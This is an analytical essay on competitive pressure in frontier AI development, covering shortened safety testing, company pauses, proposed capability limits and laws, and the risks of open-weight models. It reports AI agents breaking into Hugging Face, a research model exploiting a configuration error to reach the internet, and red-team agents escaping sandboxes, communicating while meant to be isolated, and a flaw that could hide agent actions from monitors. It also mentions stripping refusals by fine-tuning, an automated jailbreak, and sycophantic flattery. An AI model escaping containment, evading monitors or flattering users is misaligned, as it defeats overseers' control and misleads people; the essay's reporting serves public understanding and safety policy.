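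If two fully hostile teams can see each other's skill, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The weaker team will drop every precaution to win, so the leader can take only the precautions its lead allows, and that lead averages a third of μ.

The model is much harsher than the market for chatbots, where there are many releases and the runner-up still makes money. It better describes a race to build self-improving AI, if the first company to succeed would leave everyone else behind. In the model, the teams also have no way to make an agreement.

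*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, discusses agreements between developers and argues that they cooperate more easily when they trust each other, share the gains, and would all suffer if nobody cooperated. Cooperation is also easier when a developer loses little by being careful alone and gains little by rushing alone. In the payoff table, these last two conditions mean raising the 0 and lowering the 4. Regulation, liability and buyers who prefer safe products can all do this, so how strongly competition discourages testing depends on the market and the law.

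### How much is a lead worth?

Leads at the frontier are short. Amodei estimates that the gap between American companies is usually a few months at most and, according to the Associated Press, that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A three-month lead has lasting value only if the customers gained in that time stay, but some businesses already use software that routes requests among several developers' models.

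Anthropic chose not to release the first version of Claude in 2022, which let OpenAI define the market. Anthropic still had the largest stock-market debut on record, raising $81 billion on 19 November 2026. The late start did not ruin the company, but its success is weak evidence about how often companies that fall behind recover.

However, the value of a lead may be rising. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, as METR estimated, a three-month lead now covers as much progress as a six-month lead did then. If the leader's model also speeds up work on the next model, the lead can grow, making the market more like the one Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman describe.

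### Do buyers and investors reward caution?

Buyers reward the kinds of safety they can see. A business will notice if a coding agent deletes the wrong files, but it is much less likely to notice that a developer spent an extra month checking whether the model could help build a weapon. Some buyers even prefer a flaw, as ChatGPT's users did with flattery, and others leave because of a safeguard, as Hugging Face's staff did when commercial models refused to help analyse the attack.

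Amodei thinks competition can also improve safety, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. The effect is plausible because good researchers are scarce, but thezvi suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. More importantly, he considers the best current practice badly inadequate. If he is right, companies could all catch up with the safest one and still be unsafe.

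Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of 26 October 2026 that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by Tech Trenches. The warning shows that Anthropic considered the conflict between safety and speed serious enough to disclose. It is not a forecast, because companies list almost every risk they can think of in a prospectus in case investors sue over one that is missing.

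Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that it had recently delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month. On 30 November Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, and the company's shares closed up 15.9%. The rise provides almost no evidence of how investors value safety. Anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay, and as Tech Trenches points out, funds tracking MSCI's indexes had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding them.

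### How long testers get

The best-known evidence that testing has become shorter concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, which drew on eight people familiar with the company's process. They said testers had about six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, while some o3 testers had less than a week with that reasoning model, which was due out in April 2025. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

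The *Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date in May. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

The figures of six months and a few days don't measure quite the same thing, so they don't show that testing time fell by more than 95%. GPT-4's six months included work to make the model refuse harmful requests as well as tests of what it could do. The week for GPT-4o covered one set of tests, and the figure for o3 applies only to some testers. Even so, METR said at the time that it had tested o3 in a relatively short period and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores.

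OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. This must be true to some extent, since a computer can run 10,000 test conversations overnight and there is no benefit in people spending three months doing the same thing by hand. But automation mainly speeds up tests that someone has already thought of. It helps less when a biologist has to try a new idea, study the model's answer and think of a better one.

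The dispute is hard to settle because developers rarely publish evidence of what their testers would have found with more time. They could let the same outside testers continue for two months after each release, then report every serious fault the testers had missed before release. If the extra testing found no new serious faults across several releases, OpenAI's explanation would look much stronger.

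Two teams working separately can also roughly estimate how many faults both have missed. Suppose team A finds 20 faults, team B finds 15, and 10 are the same. B caught half of A's faults, so B's 15 are probably about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 30. The teams have found 25 between them, leaving about five. The true number of missed faults is probably higher, since a fault that is hard for one team to find is usually hard for the other too.

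More recent accounts suggest the pressure has continued. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026), some testers said they were getting days with a model instead of the weeks they used to get. Researchers also often have to share one connection that limits the number of requests, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of testing. Developers grant this access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with a company, and he attributes the short deadlines partly to this dependence.

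Harder tests are also more expensive. The testing company EquiStamp received a request for a cybersecurity test that would use serious unpublished flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One AI company told him not to worry, because its model could find new flaws on the open internet by itself.

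Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, thinks testing should no longer concentrate on the period just before release, because a badly behaved model can do harm during training. Testing during training would also weaken the second premise of the race argument, since developers could do more of the testing before the model is finished. They would still need to repeat important tests on the final version, which may behave differently.

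### Missing and late system cards

In 2025 three leading developers released models without the usual system card or its equivalent.

| Model | Release | Report | What the company or its adviser said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March | 16 April | The first release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April | None | It was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July | 20 August | xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

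In 2023, Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new models. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and would publish a report when the model left the experimental stage. But many people could already use the model, and calling a release experimental doesn't make it less dangerous.

OpenAI's explanation was better because GPT-4.1 was less capable than o3, for which OpenAI published a system card two days later, and so was unlikely to create a new catastrophic risk. But it could still have had ordinary faults, and customers who wanted to build products on it had good reason to ask how it behaved. OpenAI later published some safety scores for the model on a website.

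The delay was longest for Grok 4. xAI released the model the day after an earlier Grok had praised Hitler on X, and published the report six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, replied that it had tested for dangerous abilities. Outsiders, however, couldn't judge those tests until the report appeared.

None of these cases shows that a company skipped its tests. A report may be late because the tests ran late or only because writing it took longer. Until the report is published, outsiders lack the main way to tell which happened, and that is when most people are deciding whether to use the model. A delay like xAI's would probably violate California's Senate Bill 53 today.

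### The employees' letter

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies accepted the race argument. In July, employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international framework capable of slowing AI development. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) counts 1,134 signatories, while Axios reports more than 1,200, presumably because people kept signing.

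The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the rapid progress he expected to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Anthropic had called in June for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide.

Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording, so the letter was hardly a revolt against management. A company that helps write such a letter may sincerely want rules for everyone, and it may also prefer a campaign for worldwide rules to a demand that it stop alone.

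In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained why he now wanted a slowdown after rejecting one in 2023. He thought extra time would have achieved little in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively. He compared studying them to doing psychology on bacteria. Current models make faults such as deception possible to study, and he believes a year or two of extra work on those faults could greatly reduce the danger.

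He had changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of new AI and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He offers no calculation to support this fear.

Amodei is right that time is more useful when there is something to study, but he undervalues the earlier period. The method behind InstructGPT came from work on models far weaker than today's, and developers still use versions of it. Developers could also have used more time in 2023 to secure model weights and train outside testers, neither of which required a model capable of deception.

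### Pauses that happened

OpenAI and Anthropic have since slowed some of their work without waiting for everyone else.

| Company and date | What it stopped or delayed | Length | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Training to prepare its newest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the former | Yes, the large run started on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Yes, on 1 October |
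| Anthropic, November 2026 | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks | Not before January 2027 |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones | 14 days each time | A continuing experiment |

OpenAI announced its pause on August 18. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also shifted resources to safety. Four days earlier, according to Axios, Anthropic had published a 186-page report arguing that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. The payoff table predicts that OpenAI would keep training in that position, but OpenAI paused. *Path to Astra* gives the start date of the largest run.

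Part of the explanation may be that rushing had become harmful to OpenAI itself. The Hugging Face break-in had damaged its reputation, and Andrew Freedman, head of the safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. The 4 in the table is based on the assumption that a company that rushes has no accidents and keeps its staff.

The September pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate when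 they should have been isolated. OpenAI fixed the flaws before restarting, and said that no route to the internet was both easy to exploit and hidden from its monitors.

The time was clearly useful. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. But 11 days was not enough for outsiders to verify all the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in an earlier review, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the patches. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened.

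OpenAI says the eleven-day pause in September came at "a real competitive cost". Eleven days is about 12% of a three-month lead. OpenAI still had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, ready for AISI to test by December, although it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in between.

Anthropic's delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. The delay was meant to secure the company's model weights and improve the new model's alignment. Lotz reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race and said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already given up some development work. Fortune (2026) reports that it moved about 150 product engineers to security from April.

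These measures disprove the strong form of the race argument, in which no company can slow down at all unless the others do. They are weaker evidence against the version in the employees' letter. A company may be able to delay for a few weeks occasionally but not for the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. All four measures also came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord in September, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run.

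### Common limits

On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He also hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

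The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* describes a more specific proposal he made on 22 November. Developers would agree on a capability limit that none would exceed until they could monitor models better. One possible milestone for lifting the limit is a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, a monitoring method that is becoming less reliable. Altman backed the idea.

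Pachocki wants to measure capability partly by log-perplexity. This is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability a model gave to each token that actually came next in a text, so a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI published its own scores on company code that it had kept out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives the figures in the first column below. The second column converts them into a typical value of *p*, assuming natural logarithms.

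| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reliable step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that Pachocki expects but cannot name |

A measure like this has a big advantage over ordinary tests, which models often outgrow within months, because it doesn't require anyone to guess the next dangerous ability.

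But the practical problems are serious. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well and each gets a total score of 760. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its average per token is 0.76. If the other splits it into 1,200, its average is 0.63, which would put it beyond Pachocki's window even though it predicts the passage no better.

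Dividing by the number of characters would solve that problem. The companies would also have to use the same text. OpenAI's private code is unsuitable because outsiders can't check the result, and so is a published text, since a developer could train on it and spoil the comparison. A neutral body could keep a secret text and test everyone's models on it.

Even a perfect score would not reflect improvements from later training in reasoning. A company could stop at the limit and keep making its model more capable by other means, which is probably why Pachocki also wants other measurements. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind doubted that a low score proves accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief said the companies' scores are not directly comparable.

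Pachocki admitted that publishing the figures tells competitors where OpenAI stands. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, such information makes a race more dangerous, because a team that is narrowly ahead knows it could lose its lead by being careful. But companies can't enforce a shared limit without knowing whether others have reached it. Publishing the figures makes sense if it leads to an agreement fairly soon, but could otherwise be harmful.

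On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman expanded the proposal to cover AI far more intelligent than people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* defends competition because it drives progress and protects against concentrated power, but proposes limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

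That is the situation in which the payoff table favours rushing, and the proposal doesn't yet change it. Constantin notes that OpenAI doesn't give the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty for breaking the rules.

### A waiting period in law

Amodei published his own plan on the same day. He doesn't think people should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, and he wants a law with five parts:

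- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models and audit the developers' work.
- Every company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over the development of its successors.
- Regulators could block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

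Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that the speed limit he suggests is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to develop the next one. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days and doesn't apply to safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety research. Safety research is hard to separate from other research, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its usefulness.

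The main difference from OpenAI's proposal is who makes the rules. An agreement between companies works only if they can see each other's behaviour and expect to need each other's cooperation later. A law can add a fine, which can deter even a company that doesn't care about future cooperation. A law also avoids a problem Amodei raised in September, that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Agreements between rivals to hold back a product generally risk breaking competition law.

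thezvi supports most of the plan but doubts that it has enough force. The major companies already test their models and let outsiders test them, so a rule that merely requires tests would change little. What matters is who can stop a release, on what evidence, and whether that person actually will. He agrees with Amodei that a federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, and that a company that follows it should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

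The two proposals could work together. A law needs some way to decide which models are powerful enough to trigger the wait, and a common measure could provide it. Amodei welcomed OpenAI's perplexity scores as a step towards such a measure.

### Objections to slowing down

Some people object that a slowdown in the United States would help China. If American companies are six to 12 months ahead, a six-week delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of the lead. A single delay of that length would leave most of the lead intact. But if a law imposed a 90-day wait on every new generation of models and Chinese developers faced nothing similar, the lead could disappear within two to four generations. That estimate pessimistically assumes that each wait delays progress by its full length.

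Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because Chinese developers could catch up. He wants to keep advanced chips from China while the two governments negotiate, and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. thezvi believes the lead is more secure than Amodei says, because catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward. Neither has a reliable way to measure how fast Chinese developers would move if American ones stopped giving them something to copy. The risk of losing the lead is a much stronger objection to a long pause by the United States alone than to a few weeks of testing.

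A second worry is that safety rules protect the companies that are already ahead. Amodei notes that critics have accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulators. Audits and resident evaluators cost roughly the same whether a company has 200 employees or 20,000, so they burden small companies more. A cap on capability, by contrast, holds back the leaders while everyone else catches up. A law that covers only models near the frontier would spare most small companies, although a new company trying to compete there would still have to pay for the audits.

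Large amounts of money also depend on continued progress. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI. That makes a long slowdown politically difficult, but it doesn't show that one would be unwise. An accident that led to a sudden ban would probably hurt investors more than a delay they could plan for.

The opposite complaint is that the delays are too small to matter. If Anthropic works twice as fast as a year ago and loses six weeks, it can still do in the remaining 46 weeks of the year what would previously have taken 92. Even this overstates the loss, because it assumes that all work stops during the delay, when only one training run starts late. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and Fable 5.2 ten days before the company's shares began trading, so the products that earn money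 this quarter were on sale.

A short delay can be worthwhile if it lets a developer finish a particular job, as OpenAI's 11-day delay did. Securing the weights before a model exists is one such job, because a thief can keep a stolen copy forever. A stronger objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The blogger accepts that part of the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough for training to begin. An embedded evaluator could check the original date and the reason for the restart, provided Anthropic lets the evaluator publish the findings.

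## What changes when anyone can copy the weights

Anthropic delayed a training run partly to protect its weights from theft, because it could never get a stolen copy back. Developers of open-weight models choose to publish their weights. They have good reasons, but they give up most of the control they would have if the model ran only on their own servers.

### Five powers a developer loses

| Power | Model on the developer's servers | Model that people have downloaded |
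|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing it | The developer can switch it off for everyone | The developer can delete its own copy but nobody else's |
| Patching it | A fix reaches every user at once | The developer can publish a better version, and users choose whether to switch |
| Monitoring use | The developer can check requests for abuse | Only whoever runs the model can see the requests |
| Excluding users | The developer can close an account | A licence can forbid a use, but a criminal can ignore it |
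| Keeping safeguards attached | Filters run where users can't reach them | Users can delete the filters and retrain the model |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) points out that the loss is permanent. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day. If it had published the weights, it could only have published a corrected version and hoped that people would switch.

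Fine-tuning can remove refusal training at low cost, so OpenAI tested altered versions of its gpt-oss models before publishing them. Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. AISI's testers found that safeguards hardly hindered them when they gave hacking tasks to two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

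Other companies can have some of these powers. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can watch for abuse and close accounts. But if one host bans a customer, they can switch to another or rent chips and run the model themselves. Moonshot has all five powers over customers who use Kimi K3 on its own servers, but none over copies that others run.

A developer that plans to publish weights has more reason to test first, because it can't withdraw the model after release. It has to count the full harm the model could do, and in the earlier example on waiting, that was enough to justify a month of testing.

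### Stable Diffusion

The weights of Stable Diffusion leaked during a limited release in August 2022, and Stability AI published them on 22 August. Anyone with a good gaming computer could run the model for free, while DALL-E 2 was still available only through OpenAI, with a waiting list.

The published Stable Diffusion software included a filter that compared each finished picture with a list of sexual concepts and replaced any match with a black image. The filter was separate from the model, so users could turn it off. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022), Javier Rando and colleagues found that the filter did not check for violence or gore. The licence banned harmful uses, but Stability AI couldn't see who was breaking it.

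People soon built on the model in ways its developers hadn't planned. Programmers wrote free tools for controlling a figure's pose or repairing part of a picture, and artists trained versions on their own work. Others made sexual images of real people without their consent. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images, reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted more than 20,000 AI-generated images in a month. The foundation's analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The forum's users favoured open models, above all Stable Diffusion.

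Stability AI tried to address this in November 2022 with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it trained on a subset of LAION-5B after removing most sexual images. Some users disliked the results and stayed with the older versions. Runway, which had published version 1.5, deleted its copy in August 2024, but copies posted by others stayed online.

An optional filter still protects people who would rather not see such pictures by accident, but it does almost nothing to stop people who want them. The limited release gave Stability AI a few extra days, and the company doesn't seem to have planned to use them for anything that would have prevented these harms.

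### The LLaMA leak

Meta was more selective with LLaMA, a family of language models announced on 24 February 2023. The four models ranged from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that banned commercial use. On 3 March someone on 4chan, an anonymous message board, posted a link to the weights.

Meta asked websites to take down copies of LLaMA's weights, but the files kept circulating. Within about two weeks, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Bulgaria, had written software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. A team at Stanford fine-tuned the same model to follow instructions for less than $600. Two US senators wrote to Meta in June to warn about fraud and malware. Meta had no way to see what people did with the copies, so nobody can say how much fraud or malware LLaMA caused.

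The leak was predictable. Suppose a developer approves 1,000 people and each has only a one in 1,000 chance of sharing the file. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 50 people it would be about 5%. Limited access to weights can therefore work for a small group, especially if the developer keeps the file on machines it controls, but not for long with a large group of strangers who each get a copy.

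Meta's vetting and licence for LLaMA were most effective against the people least likely to do harm. The licence kept companies from safely building products on the model, but a fraudster could ignore it and download the leaked copy. Meta dropped these restrictions in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 for commercial use to almost anyone who accepted its terms.

### What people gain from open weights

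Independent researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal activity, change part of it to see what happens, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, none of which they can do through an API. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on such access. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed an automatic way of defeating refusals on Vicuna, a chatbot that other researchers had made from LLaMA. The same attack often worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Their developers learned about a serious weakness from research that needed another model's weights, though attackers could read that research too.

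Running a model locally also protects privacy, since a hospital can use it on patients' records without sending them to another company. Many firms want something between running a model themselves and sending data to its developer. Airbnb's customer-service agent uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Airbnb runs its few Chinese models only through approved American hosts. This keeps customers' data away from Alibaba, but Airbnb still has to trust the hosts.

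Local control lets a firm fit the model to its work. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, gives examples from a congressional report. Airbnb told the investigators that closed models gave it "limited flexibility". Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own model. But local control doesn't remove faults already in the weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites tests in which Chinese models were much easier to hijack than American ones. DoorDash, the delivery company, told the same congressional investigators that it treats such a model's output as untrusted, which is a sensible rule for any model.

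The difference in cost can be very large. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to work out the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

AISI didn't run the open-weight models through their developers' own services, so its actual costs may have differed from the figures. The figures also leave out the cost of buying chips and running the models privately, as well as tasks that only one model could do. DeepSeek V4-Pro was clearly worse than Opus 4.5 at long attacks, so its low price is less of an advantage there.

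Part of the saving comes from competition. Any company with servers can offer the same open-weight model, so hosts have to compete on price. The Manhattan Institute expects this to push prices towards the cost of computing. In August 2026, open-weight models accounted for 60% of the tokens that Americans requested through OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many different models. The congressional investigators warned that this figure could understate the popularity of open-weight models because it misses private use. The figure could also be too high, since people who use a service for switching between models probably care more than most about price.

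Finally, nobody can take away a model that a business has already downloaded. Customers of Claude Fable 5 lost access in June 2026 because of a US government order, and they had no copy of the model. A company running GLM-5.2 on its own machines could have kept using it. But its copy will slowly go out of date, and the company depends on the developer's goodwill for a better one.

Open weights help defenders as well as ordinary customers. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack on its servers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, replied that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face's experience supports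 Delangue in that it shows defenders should have a capable model with few refusals, but a vetted programme could also give them one if it admitted people quickly enough.

### A test of marginal risk

A developer comparing these benefits with the dangers has to know how much of the danger comes from its own release. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring marginal risk against closed models and older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes the six steps of this method.

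A recent experiment makes a good example. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so the code for a security fix can appear before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how researchers got GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The six steps apply to it as follows:

1. Specify the threat. A criminal reads a fix, works out what was wrong, and attacks people who don't have the update yet.
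2. Estimate the risk without open models. Skilled attackers have studied fixes in this way for many years, but the work takes expertise and time.
3. Look at existing defences. Firefox updates itself, and the developers of closed models can filter requests and close accounts.
4. Find evidence of the added risk. The experiment shows that the attack is possible and cheap with GLM 5.3. It doesn't show what the same people could have done without it, or that any criminal has tried.
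5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition. Mozilla could publish its fixes later or ship them sooner. A maker of hospital equipment, whose customers may take months to install anything, has fewer options.
6. State the uncertainties. The main ones are how much skill the model's user needs and how many criminals lacked only that skill.

The added risk to Firefox users is probably real but manageable, because Mozilla can shorten the gap. The risk is more worrying for software that people update slowly. A single "cyber risk" rating would have hidden that difference.

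People most often try to skip the fourth step. A researcher may show that a model explains how to do something dangerous but not check whether a search engine explains it equally well. Kapoor and colleagues found that the research of the time was too weak to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that people who disagreed had often studied different steps. Their paper dates from early 2024, so its conclusion about cyberattacks shouldn't reassure anyone about models that can now attack a simulated network.

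One model can also add much more to some harms than to others. GPT-2 probably added little to the supply of fake news, because people already wrote plenty of it. Stable Diffusion added a lot to the supply of fake sexual images, because before 2022 making each one with image editing software took skill and perhaps an hour.

### When small additions add up

Critics of the test object that a series of releases that each look harmless can do a lot of damage together. Suppose a release is acceptable if it adds no more than 5 units of harm a year, and ten developers each publish a model that adds 4. Every release passes, but together they add 40 units a year. Each release also raises the baseline against which the next one is judged. Two developers can each justify a release if they expect the other to publish something similar soon.

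Defenders of the test can reply that a single developer doesn't control the total. If nine similar models are already on the internet, withholding the tenth will prevent at most 4 units of harm, and users will lose whatever benefits it would have brought. The harms from different models also don't always add up. Ten models that can all write scam emails won't produce ten times as many scams, because scammers also need victims and bank accounts. Most of the damage comes from the first such model, and the others mostly share its users.

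The reply is right about the tenth developer's decision, but it doesn't help a government that wants to avoid the 40 units. The government needs a limit that applies to all ten developers and a fixed baseline, like those in the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks. But a fixed baseline is a poor guide to a single release. Compared with the tools of 2021, almost any current model looks dangerous, even one weaker than fifty others already available. It makes sense to use today's baseline to decide whether withholding one model would help, and a fixed baseline to decide whether everyone should stop.

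### What governments do about open weights

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on telecommunications, reported to the Biden administration on whether to restrict open weights. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions, or to rule them out later. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the marginal risk grew.

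The Trump administration more firmly favours American open models. On 4 August 2026, the White House showed AI companies its framework for a voluntary review of models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). The review covers only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* ("White House AI review excludes American open-weight models", 2026). Open models might face review later if their abilities jump. The White House had no plans to publish the framework (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*), so these details come from people who had seen it.

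Exempting open models from review before release is understandable while they are weaker, but that review is most valuable when nobody can undo the release. If officials wait until an open model turns out to be dangerous, thousands of people will already have copies.

Chinese models are a separate worry in Washington. Reuters reported in November that officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but the government had not restricted the companies that make them. The congressional report recommended that the United States build up its own open-weight industry, an idea Uren supports. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting American developers cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they regularly release capable open-weight models that have passed independent tests. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution,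 Not a Threat* argues against restrictions, partly on the grounds that open models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information.

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of open-source general-purpose models can skip some of the technical documents that others must write, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. They lose this exemption if their model poses a "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. They then have the same duties to test, secure and report as developers of closed models.

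Some of the best open models may fall just short of that line. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations to train V4-Pro, 3% below it. The estimate is uncertain, so the true figure could be on either side. The European Commission can apply the stricter duties to a model below the line. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but the order wouldn't remove the copies on people's computers.

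China's government has encouraged open releases without promising to allow them forever. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that when President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI in a July 2026 speech, he also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Some listeners nevertheless concluded that he had settled the matter in favor of openness.

Three months later China proposed export controls on some advanced AI technology. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the details. A company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any of these conditions:

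- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain abilities.

China's proposed AI export controls would exempt technology already released as open source, and foreigners could still use the models through an API. Newly open-sourced technology might get automatic approval. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, cites a ministry spokesperson who promised immediate clearance once a company files the paperwork. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear how this would work in practice. The rules could matter most just before publication, when a Chinese developer wants to send the weights to foreign cloud companies so they can offer the model on release day.

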